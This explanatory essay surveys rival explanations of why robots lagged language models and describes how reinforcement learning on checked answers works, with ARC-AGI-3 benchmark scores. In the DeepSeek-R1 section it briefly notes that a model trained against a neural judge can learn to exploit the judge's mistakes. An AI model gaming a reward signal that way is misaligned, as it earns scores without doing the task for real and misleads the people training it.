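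The first study covered seven policies for DROID, a robot-arm set-up that many laboratories share. These were all the public, general-purpose DROID policies known to work in new environments without further training. Each was built on π0 or on PaliGemma, the vision-language model inside π0. After each comparison of two policies, evaluators also ran the other five on the same task. The average scores of all seven provided a reference ranking for judging both RoboArena and a conventional evaluation.

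The conventional evaluation used 17 tasks and 44 attempts per policy, which was typical of the field. With 44 attempts each, two policies that succeed about half the time can be reliably told apart only if their success rates differ by roughly 20 percentage points or more. Pairwise testing lets laboratories combine their attempts and include a wider range of rooms and tasks. But it only ranks policies, and the best of seven policies may still fail too often to be useful in a home.

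## Competing explanations of why robots lagged, 2024–2026

By any test, robots in 2026 were still far behind language models. The newsletter ChinaTalk sent a team to the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin that November, and the team's main takeaway was "The robots still suck", despite real gains in benchmark scores, hardware and RL. Researchers blame a shortage of data, the long evolution of human movement, algorithms that need too many examples, hands that lack a sense of touch, and the mathematics of copying continuous movements. These explanations could all be partly right, but they lead to different forecasts because each implies that something different has to change before robots catch up.

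### The 100,000-year data gap

The best-known estimate of the data shortage comes from Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. He is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines. His calculation has three steps:

1. A large vision-language model trains on so much text and so many images that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view them all.
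2. A robot needs video paired with motion commands, and the largest teleoperated dataset contains about one year of this.
3. Companies took a little under a year to collect that dataset, so at the same rate they will need about 100,000 years to match the language data.

Goldberg cites a social-media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence for the first figure and doesn't show the working, but it is easy to get a similar number. Suppose a model trains on 15 trillion tokens, a token averages three quarters of a word, and a person reads 240 words per minute without ever stopping:

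15 trillion × 0.75 ÷ 240 = 47 billion minutes, or about 89,000 years

The figure of one year of robot data is also about right for the time, since π0's 10,000 hours equal 1.1 years. The assumption that data collection would stay at a constant rate is much weaker and has already proved false.

On 31 August 2026, Maniformer, a Shanghai company founded that February, announced that it had collected a million hours of data, according to Gasgoo's *After 1 Million Hours, Why Are Robots Still "Hungry"?* (2026). That is about 114 years, which shrinks the gap from 100,000 times to 877 times. Maniformer would need about 440 years to close the gap if it kept collecting a million hours every six months, but less than ten if its total doubled every year.

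A determined industry could probably also afford to close the data gap. Maniformer pays people about $12 per usable hour to do housework with its equipment, ChinaTalk reports. At that rate, paying contributors for 100,000 years of data would cost about $10.5 billion. Chinese companies working on AI for robots raised $13 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, according to Arab News' *China’s robot makers have mastered the moves*. The estimate leaves out devices, processing and the work of finding enough different homes and tasks.

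However, the million hours come from people who wear cameras and wrist sensors or hold a gripper, so they contain no commands to a robot's motors and are not robot data in Goldberg's sense. Gasgoo points out that robots differ in their hands, joints, strength and control frequency, and that developers can't necessarily convert a person's movement into control signals. On a strict reading of Goldberg's definition, Maniformer's data might not narrow the gap at all.

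Companies collect it anyway because teleoperation is so slow. He He, a vice president at JD Technology, said that a year earlier an operator might work with a robot for eight hours to get one hour of usable data. Chen observes in *Take Ten-Thousand* that nobody can gather data on hands passively, the way a social-media company gathers clicks.

The million hours is also Maniformer's own claim. Global Times' *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads* quotes an estimate by the brokerage GF Securities that puts the world's total at under 500,000 hours, less than Maniformer says it has by itself. GF Securities may be counting different kinds of data, or its figure may be out of date.

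### What an hour of robot data is worth

GF Securities thinks practical robots need at least 10 million hours of data. Maniformer's chief executive, Yao Maoqing, has talked of tens or even hundreds of millions of hours, and Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years equals about 877 million hours. Gasgoo treats Yao's figures as an industry judgement rather than an engineering result. Nobody seems to have derived any of these targets from an experiment.

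The comparison with language also depends on which language model one picks. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens equal 1,800 years of reading, or 16 million hours, by the calculation above. A robot equivalent of GPT-3 would then need only 16 times as much data as Maniformer claims to have.

A bigger problem is that a token and a second of robot experience are different units. Someone reading 240 words per minute takes in 5.3 tokens per second, so Goldberg's comparison implicitly counts each second of robot data as about 5.3 tokens. But one second of commands for an 18-control robot like π0's contains 900 numbers. If each number counted as a token, a million hours would equal 3.2 trillion tokens, or ten times GPT-3's training data. That figure is far too high, because most of those numbers are almost the same as the ones just before them. The right conversion rate could be anywhere between 5.3 and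 900 tokens per second, or below 5.3 if the robot has already folded the same towel many times.

More hours of data do not necessarily give robots broader skills. Over four years, machines at Goldberg's own company, Ambi, collected 22 years of robot data while sorting more than 100 million packages. This is about 20 times as much as the teleoperated dataset he cites, but it has taught the machines to sort and stack packages, not to do housework. RT-1's results likewise suggested that the variety of data matters more than the quantity. Gasgoo reports that the industry has not agreed on whether it is better to fold clothes once in each of 1,000 homes or 100,000 times with one robot.

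Data quality matters too. Robot makers told Yicai Global (*China's Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck*, 2026) that the data they buy is inconsistent and that collection centres lack the complexity of real factories. Maniformer rejects much of what its contributors send in, sometimes because they did the task too quickly or with bad form.

Video and simulation could add to the total. Goldberg estimates that YouTube contains about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people cooking, folding and stacking. But he doesn't expect researchers to be able to recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video in the foreseeable future. He is also sceptical of simulation for handling objects, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

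Some companies are betting on simulated training data. Jia Kui, chief executive of the simulation company DexForce, argues in The Standard's *Chinese startup DexForce trains humanoid robots using virtual data to slash costs* that relying only on real-world data would take 10 trillion samples. At a conference in Austin where several start-ups were backing simulation, one entrepreneur told ChinaTalk that none of the data-collection companies would exist in a year.

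Goldberg proposes getting robots into paid work sooner by combining learned models with conventional engineering, such as explicit geometry and motion planning. The robots could then collect data as they work, as Waymo's taxis and Ambi's sorting robots do. He accepts that models trained on data will eventually beat hand-engineered ones, so his disagreement with the optimists is mainly about timing. The Robot Report describes a heated debate among roboticists over which approach to pursue.

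The data explanation fits the history well. Language models improved first because the text already existed, and π0.5 generally did better as its developers added training locations. But it doesn't explain why people need less data. An 18-year-old has been awake for about 105,000 hours, roughly a tenth of Maniformer's total, and can load a dishwasher in a kitchen she has never seen. So the amount of data a robot needs must depend heavily on how it learns.

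### Moravec's paradox and the brain's head start

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He thought this was because perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", had evolved over perhaps less than 100,000 years.

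Erdil (2024), in *Moravec’s paradox and its implications*, turns this into a more careful argument by comparing the brain with an AI system:

1. **Computation.** The brain has about 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons), and each fires between 1 and 100 times per second. If each firing counts as roughly one arithmetic operation, the brain performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ operations per second, similar to a single H100, a widely used AI chip.
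2. **Training.** A person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30, so the brain's "training" takes 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations. Erdil judges that leading AI systems already use at least as much.
3. **Storage.** At one byte per synapse, the brain holds 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes (at two bits per pair it would be 750). Either way, the genome is more than 100,000 times too small to specify the strength of every synapse.
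4. **Learning.** Genes can therefore describe the brain's general structure, its way of learning and some instincts, but each person has to learn most skills during their lifetime.
5. **Algorithms.** AI systems match or exceed the brain in computation and use far more data, yet they still do worse at some tasks. The brain must have better algorithms for those tasks.

Erdil expects the brain's advantage to be greatest at very old skills that strongly affected survival, such as seeing and moving. Language is recent by evolutionary standards. AI developers could also make up for worse algorithms by training on far more text than anyone could read.

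Erdil's argument gives a rough test for which jobs AI will automate first. If evolution has brought everyone close to the best possible design for a skill, people should differ little at it after similar amounts of practice, so large differences suggest a skill that AI will automate sooner. The best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones, so Erdil expects AI to automate the abstract parts of research relatively early, along with software engineering. He expects plumbing, surgery and car repair to take longer because they require difficult perception and movement. He thinks a pharmacist's work requires little of either, even though the pharmacist is physically present.

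In the discussion below the essay, one reader objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another answered that walking, unlike gymnastics, is an ancient skill, and that an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, only 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take. An ordinary chess player given that much extra time would still lose to a champion. The test depends on how one divides up skills, so it is at best a weak guide.

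*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* disputes the paradox itself, on the grounds that nobody has ever tested it. A fair test would compare how difficult a broad sample of tasks is for people and for AI. Researchers instead see a paradox because they focus on tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, and ignore the many that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices.

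The essay also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs Moravec admired worked only in narrow domains with fixed rules, and reasoning about the real world requires common sense, which is supposed to be hard for computers. Reasoning may depend on the older skills instead of being a thin layer on top of them. Computer vision, once a standard example of the paradox, improved dramatically around 2012 when researchers ran neural networks on graphics chips, although most of the ideas dated from the 1980s. A similar breakthrough in robotics could come at any time, so the essay calls the paradox "false comfort" for people worried about robots taking jobs.

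The vision example is a serious problem for Moravec's version. Sight is hundreds of millions of years old, yet machines quickly got better at recognising objects. Erdil's version holds up better because it allows large amounts of data and computation to compensate for worse algorithms. But this makes it less of a rival to the data explanation. It would explain why robots need more data than people do, and it is compatible with rapid progress if someone supplies that data.

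The order in which AI has mastered tasks doesn't show which explanation is right either. AI mastered software before plumbing, as Erdil predicted, but that could also be because programmers had put vast amounts of code online, while plumbers had not recorded their hand movements.

### Learning on the job

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem", meaning that robots need a better way of learning. He argues that people can teleoperate existing robots to do useful work after very little training, so the cameras, motors and grippers must already be good enough. A system that learned as people do could then operate the same robots. In his view, companies have to visit a thousand homes to teach robots to pick up dishes only because they have no such system.

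Patel makes the same argument about office work. At a dinner, a biologist told him that part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell), and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model for this. Patel thought the reply missed the point because her lab prepares slides in its own way and she will have some other small task next week, so training a new model for each one would not be worthwhile. He also cites the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who notes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy almost immediately. AI systems that learned like people should be able to do the same.

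Imitation may be part of the problem. A language model that often sees a phrase in a certain context becomes more likely to produce it there, whereas a person who hears an odd phrase can ask what it means. Similarly, a robot trained by behaviour cloning learns that people pause before pulling a drawer, but not whether the pause achieves anything. RL can help because it rewards results, but Patel is pessimistic about scaling it in its current form, partly because Toby Ord estimates that it would take a million times more computation to match the gain from one past generation of GPT models.

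The success of human teleoperators is good evidence that current hardware can do more than current software makes it do. It is weaker evidence that a lack of data isn't the problem, because a new operator may need only an hour with the controls thanks to decades of experience with how objects such as cups and cloth behave. A robot model with similarly broad experience might also need only an hour of further training.

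There are early signs that robots can learn simple tasks quickly. According to Arab News, the American company Generalist says its GEN-1.5 model completed around 60% of simple tasks after viewing a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. If independent tests confirm this on a wide range of tasks, it will be evidence against the claim that robots need a fundamentally new algorithm to learn quickly. A 60% success rate on simple tasks is still far below what a person would achieve after the same demonstration.

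A reader commenting on Patel's essay suggested that even if each AI system needs 1,000 times as much experience as a person, tens of thousands of copies could collect it simultaneously and share what they learn, so together they might learn a new job faster than a person would. This is more plausible for office software than for robots, because each extra robot costs money, takes up space and breaks things. It also works badly for rare situations, because even a large fleet can't collect 1,000 examples of a particular customer's broken dishwasher.

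Patel's view implies that robots will improve at tasks developers have recorded but remain poor at new ones. He also expects AI to eventually learn as the brain does, perhaps reaching human-level learning on the job 5 to 10 years after late 2025. If he is right that hardware is mostly adequate, useful robots could follow soon after.

### Hands that can't feel

The roboticist Rodney Brooks doubts that the hardware is good enough. He has built humanoids since 1992, and his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he calls it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades.

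Brooks bases part of his case on the history of robot hands. Engineers developed the gripper with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and it is still the most common robot hand. One German company sells more than 1,000 varieties. Researchers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but he writes that none has had the strength, toughness and working life that industry needs. The OpenAI team had similar trouble with its Rubik's cube hand, whose tendons kept wearing out.

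The other part concerns what demonstrations leave out. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who lists four limits of the usual recordings:

- The operator can't feel forces at the robot's wrists.
- The operator can do little with the fingers except open and close them.
- The robot has almost no sense of touch.
- Movements are accurate to only about 1 to 3 cm, judging from videos.

A robot can fold a T-shirt within these limits because it can pinch the cloth and see whether it has a good grip. Holson has proposed harder tasks that an eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out and fastening a button, or cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand.

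By this account, more video alone wouldn't be enough. A video of someone opening a jar shows how the hand moves but not how hard it squeezes, so a robot imitating it has to guess the force. Brooks is particularly critical of Figure and Tesla, which in 2025 announced plans to teach humanoids mainly from video of people. He argues that learning worked so well for speech partly because engineers already knew which parts of the sound signal matter. Software cuts the recording into frames of about 25 milliseconds and separates its frequencies before the network receives it.

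Developers have started to record more than video. ACE Robotics uses wearable sensors to capture workers' grip forces, according to Arab News, and City News Service's *Shanghai's Maniformer Surpasses 1 Million Hours of Physical AI Data* lists tactile feedback among the signals Maniformer processes. But a robot also needs its own sensors to make full use of such recordings, and good robotic hands are expensive. Sharpa's best models cost $50,000 each, ChinaTalk found.

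Some robots already do precise work. The battery maker CATL says that robots from Spirit AI plug in flexible wires during battery tests with a success rate above 99%. This is hard to reconcile with a general precision limit of 1 to 3 cm, though the robots do one job in one factory. A robot that handles one type of connector can also rely on the connector's position and shape, unlike a robot searching through a kitchen drawer.

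Brooks and Patel disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they are thinking of different tasks. Existing robots can fold towels and move dishes under human control, so better software should let them do those jobs alone. Nobody has shown that an operator can make them do everything a plumber does. A fairly inexpensive way to test whether hardware is the obstacle for a particular task is to have a skilled person attempt it by teleoperation at a useful speed. If she fails, better software may not be enough. If she succeeds and the robot's own policy fails, the hands are probably not the main problem.

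Roboticists disagree about how much the robot brain is holding the field back. Gao Yang, a co-founder of Spirit AI, told Reuters that "the brain is indeed the weakest link" in robotics. A roboticist told ChinaTalk in 2025 that solving the general robot brain would be only about 20% of the way to having any real impact on the world. Gao's company makes robot brains, Yao's sells data, and Goldberg's and Brooks's sell working machines that combine learning with conventional engineering. None of the four is neutral, but each may have chosen his business because of his beliefs, so his commercial interest doesn't show that he is wrong.

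### When copying movements goes wrong

A more theoretical explanation is that errors compound more severely when a model copies movements than when it copies words. In the setting that Foster and colleagues studied, the number of demonstrations needed grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This growth comes from the scoring, because a failure can waste more steps in a longer task. If each attempt is scored only as a success or a failure, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations, provided that the demonstrator's policy is no harder to learn for longer tasks.

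The guarantee doesn't help with continuous commands, because its error measure treats any inexact match as a complete miss. Suppose a demonstrator always turns a joint by 10 degrees and the imitator always turns it by 10.001. The difference would barely affect the robot, but the measured error is the same as if the imitator had turned the joint by 90 degrees.

Simchowitz and colleagues base their proof on two systems whose demonstrations are too similar for the learner to tell apart. Either system would settle down if left alone. Each demonstrator keeps its own system steady, but its commands would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe, but it would imitate the demonstrations poorly. Any smooth, deterministic policy that imitates them well will destabilise at least one of the systems, and its small errors will then grow exponentially.

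For example, suppose an error of 0.1 mm grows by 10% with each command (an invented rate). After 100 commands it is 1.4 metres. If better training cuts the initial error to 0.01 mm, the error reaches the same size only 24 commands later, or about half a second at 50 commands per second. So in this worst case, more recordings of the same kind would help very little.

Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a system designed to be difficult. Simple behaviour cloning did so badly that sending random commands, or none at all, eventually produced smaller errors. Diffusion policies, which generate movements from noise much as π0 does, did better, and executing four or eight commands at a time improved them further. However, no learned policy did better than sending no commands. If a system is unstable when left alone, like a broom balanced on a palm, no method that learns only from recordings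 can avoid exponential errors in the worst case. Varied demonstrations help because they include examples of recovering from small deviations.

These results help explain why roboticists needed action chunking and more complex policies, but they don't convincingly explain most of the gap that remained by 2025. If exponentially growing errors were the main problem, robots should have done short tasks almost perfectly and failed at long ones. But RT-2 failed at the short task of pushing a pen, while π0.5 can clean a whole kitchen, according to its developers. Language models also had to learn to recover from their own mistakes, and they managed it much sooner. The theory does strengthen the case for letting robots practise.

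### What would change if one thing improved

The data and algorithm explanations are closely related, because an algorithm that learns twice as efficiently needs half as much data. Measured in Goldberg's units, developers could close the remaining 877-fold gap by collecting 877 times as much data, by making algorithms learn 877 times as efficiently, or by improving both about 30-fold. The two explanations are therefore hard to tell apart while both data and algorithms are improving. The hardware explanation is easier to separate, since it implies that robots will remain unable to do some tasks however much their software improves.

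The table shows what each explanation most naturally predicts if only one thing improves. These predictions are inferred from the arguments, and proponents mostly didn't state them in this form.

| Explanation | Only data improves | Only algorithms improve | Only hands improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Robots improve steadily, especially at tasks with varied recordings | Small gains until someone collects more data | Little change, and older recordings may not suit the new hands |
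| Evolution's head start | Robots catch up, but need far more data than people | Large gains if developers match the brain's methods for perception and movement | Little change |
| No human-like learning | Robots master recorded tasks but need more data for each new job | Existing robots soon do most of what a teleoperator can make them do | Little change |
| Poor hands and touch | Gains at tasks like folding, then a plateau where touch matters | The same plateau, reached with less data | Teleoperators can do more tasks immediately, and robots can learn them from new recordings |
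| Compounding error | More of the same helps little, but varied recordings and corrections help a lot | Large gains, especially at long tasks | Small gains, if the new hands make mistakes easier to correct |

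## Reinforcement learning on top of language models, tested in unfamiliar games, 2024–2026

From late 2024, RL was again central to AI research, this time as a later stage of training for language models that had already learned by imitation. OpenAI's o1 and o3 made the approach famous. These models write out their reasoning before they answer, and RL makes them more likely to reason in ways that lead to correct answers. By September 2026, a newer OpenAI model could work out an unfamiliar puzzle game in fewer moves than a typical person, whereas the agents of the 2010s needed at least hundreds of hours of practice at each game. But these results come almost entirely from games that wait for the player to move, so they are weak evidence about robots.

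### How a model learns from checked answers

RL with verifiable rewards uses questions whose answers a program can check. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek did this. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and turned it into a reasoning model called R1-Zero:

1. The software picks a question in mathematics, coding or logic.
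2. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning first. It chooses tokens partly at random, so the answers differ.
3. A program scores each answer. It compares a mathematical result with the correct one, or runs the model's code on test cases. The model also gets some reward for using the requested format.
4. The software calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the other 15:

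advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

5. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. It limits the size of each change and penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

Suppose two of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so a correct answer has an advantage of 2.65 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.38. Training therefore pushes up the probability of each correct answer seven times as hard as it pushes down the probability of each wrong one.

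Nobody scores the individual steps. If the model rechecks an earlier step in a successful answer and finds a mistake, training makes that passage more likely along with the rest of the answer. During training, R1-Zero's reasoning grew longer, and the model checked its own work more often. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The method needs a reliable, fast checker. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to judge answers to the reasoning questions, because a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. They did need such judges to make R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero, helpful in ordinary conversation, but used them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of RL, since training with them for longer risked the same exploitation. They also did little RL on software engineering because the tests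 took too long to run. Feedback would take even longer from a dishwasher with a two-hour cycle.

### Why pretraining has to come first

Training can only make a correct answer more likely if the model produces one. If a model answers a question correctly 1 time in 10, 81% of groups of 16 answers will contain at least one correct answer (1 − 0.9¹⁶). If it succeeds 1 time in 10 million, only about one group in 625,000 will.

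R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. A constant success rate of 1 in 10 would have produced about 530,000 correct answers. At 1 in 10 million, there would have been a 59% chance of getting none.

A group of 16 wrong answers is as uninformative as the dishwashing robot's early failures. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a critical challenge and notes that one later method, DAPO, simply drops questions that the model never solves. This saves computation but doesn't help the model solve those questions. Training on easier questions may help if it raises the model's success rate on the hard ones from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000.

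Guo and colleagues describe their method as "pure reinforcement learning" because R1-Zero didn't copy human-written solutions after pretraining. But they acknowledge that its pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let it generate plausible answers that RL could reinforce. Some of the web pages in that data also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that a pretrained model can improve without further demonstrations, but it is no evidence that RL can work without any human data. The VPT experiments in Minecraft had a similar result.

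### Ord's argument that this kind of RL scales poorly

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that the gains from this kind of RL would soon become too expensive. He based his estimate mainly on charts of AIME scores that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3:

- Using 100 times as much computation for RL raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%.
- Letting o1 use 100 times as much computation to answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%.
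- Over the longer range covered by o1 and o3 together, 10,000 times as much RL raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

RL computation thus had to increase roughly 10,000-fold to produce the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in thinking. Ord concluded that any given improvement takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL computation as in thinking length.

He then compared RL with pretraining. Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining computation as the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that a model would need about 1,000 times as much thinking to get the same benefit as one of those increases. RL would need twice as many factors of ten, six rather than three, which is about a million times as much computation.

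By this account, RL seemed cheap at first only because companies had spent so little on it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, spending ten times as much on it raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. When the two cost the same, as a chart from xAI suggested for its Grok 4 model in July 2025, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5, from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap improvement, after which companies would mostly have to pay for models to think for longer each time someone used them.

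As with the dishwashing robot, the underlying problem is that a long attempt produces only a single score. Ord estimates that RL yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computation as next-word prediction.

Ord's figure of a million is very uncertain because it combines several rough conversions, relies heavily on one company's results in one exam, and assumes that the relationship holds far beyond the range of the charts. Better questions and training methods could also make RL more efficient, and companies have good reasons to keep such improvements secret. Sceptics reply that the possibility of a secret breakthrough isn't a reason to expect one. That seems right, but Ord's extrapolation also assumes that the methods of 2024 and 2025 won't improve much.

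### ARC-AGI-3, a test with no instructions

The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small puzzle games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can press a few keys or select a cell, but it isn't told what the keys do or how to win and has to find out by playing. The games use no words or familiar symbols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

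Twenty-five of the games are public. The foundation tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for a competition. Both sets are harder than the public one and differ from it in their rules.

The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with people seeing the game for the first time:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. If every game had five levels, an agent that finished only the first level of each, at human efficiency, would average 6.7%.

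The leading models did far worse than that when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 0.50%. The table shows how quickly scores on the semi-private games then rose under the foundation's standard testing conditions. The July figures come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), and the September figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

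| Date (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. If that is right, Astra's 62.7% on harder games was probably already above an average person's score.

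Some of the early difficulty may have come from the grid format. *DiG-bench* (2026) tested people and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on five games that imitated the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but used short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini averaged 29 steps per level and people 47, but the medians were almost the same, at 24 and 23. The same model had scored 0.40% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games in March. The text games couldn't reproduce some of the spatial puzzles, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

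Language models also overtook the best agent trained specifically by RL, though the comparison is indirect. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the top AI system in a 2025 preview of ARC-AGI-3 was StochasticGoose, which combined an image-processing network with RL and scored 12.58%. The preview came before the final set of games, so its scores aren't comparable with later ones. In the 2026 competition, ARC Prize (2026) awarded the first milestone prize to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

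### The dispute over 99.9%

GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on the semi-private games when ARC Prize tested it with a different harness, the software that feeds a model its observations and keeps its notes. In the standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 in the standard harness.

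OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. It wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after each action and had to work out the game again. The harness also removed the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. With OpenAI's settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without company-specific settings keeps comparisons fair.

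When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that rival developers can't use the adapter, while TNW says any developer can use the features through OpenAI's public interface. Both can be true, since outside developers can use the features, but only with OpenAI's models.

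The 62.7% score is more useful for comparing Astra with other models, because they took the test under similar conditions. But 99.9% seems a better measure of what Astra can do. The adapter lets it remember its own thinking, as human players can, and ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't mention any hints about the games. OpenAI also didn't gain much by picking the best run, because Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at all six levels of reasoning effort.

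A harness that contains strategies for particular games may not help with others. In the foundation's own early tests, a specially built harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also thinks that companies had trained their models, perhaps unintentionally, on many puzzles resembling its earlier tests. Gemini 3, for example, used the correct number-to-colour code without being given it. Similar training may have helped Astra, since the public games had been available for more than five months, though memorised solutions are less useful on the semi-private games.

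OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people might look back on it as the first artificial general intelligence, Live Science reports. ARC Prize doesn't think its test shows that Astra has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the organisation had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove general intelligence.

### What the scores imply about learning

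With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more exploration than people even after it could finish the games. It now finds that leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have figured out how a game works.

This is a large improvement in sample efficiency. DQN needed 926 hours of play for one Atari game, while people can finish most ARC-AGI-3 games in a few minutes and Astra usually needs fewer moves than they do. The comparison leaves out Astra's enormous training, but a robot company would gladly train a model once at great expense if it then learned quickly in each new kitchen. Astra's results are also evidence against a strong version of the claim that today's AI can't learn on the job. However, they cover only short jobs, and Astra learns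 by keeping notes and reasoning about them.

The results do less to settle the dispute about RL. Scores on the same harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models tested within about two months of each other, so progress hadn't stalled a year after Ord's essay. But the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from RL rather than pretraining or other changes. RL could scale as badly as Ord says while companies find other ways to improve their models.

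Ord also thinks that much of the benefit of RL comes from letting models think for longer. Astra's results on this are mixed. In the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. But the maximum-effort run cost less ($26,098 compared with $38,166), possibly because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". That run cost $23,457, more than the 99.9% run, so the model may still have done a lot of thinking in its visible notes.

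### Longer games and games that don't wait

Language models have also made progress in much longer games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen and beat the card game Slay the Spire. The model also completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after its training cutoff. OpenAI mentions only the first stages of Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players change the rules.

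These are individual playthroughs that OpenAI chose to mention, so they don't show how often the model succeeds. Pokémon is also a poor test of learning from scratch, because a language model could have learned from the detailed guides fans have written. Drawing on those guides would be knowledge transfer, in the terms used for robots. The sequel to Slay the Spire is a better test of adaptation, but it still resembles the original.

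NetHack, a dungeon game that can last for tens of thousands of turns, was much harder for earlier models. When BALROG, a collection of games for testing language models, came out in 2024, the best model made less than 2% of the possible progress in NetHack. We can't infer much about models like Astra from a result this old, but it shows that fluent language alone didn't produce competent play over a long game.

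All these games let the player think before acting. The foundation made ARC-AGI-3 turn-based to test reasoning instead of reflexes. Nothing in a game changes until the agent moves, and thinking time doesn't affect the score. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens of reasoning before each move, at 100 tokens per second (both figures are invented). That reasoning takes five seconds. In the same time, AlphaStar could take up to 22 actions, and a robot running π0 at full speed would need 250 commands.

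SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, comes closer to real-time control. It combines a Gemini model with training in 3D video games, where it follows instructions using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can also practise in a new game while Gemini sets tasks and scores its attempts. But DeepMind acknowledged that precise control was still difficult and that SIMA 2 had a short memory, partly to keep its responses fast. Astra did so much better with the adapter because it could retain more of its earlier reasoning, but an agent that also has to respond quickly can't simply copy that solution.

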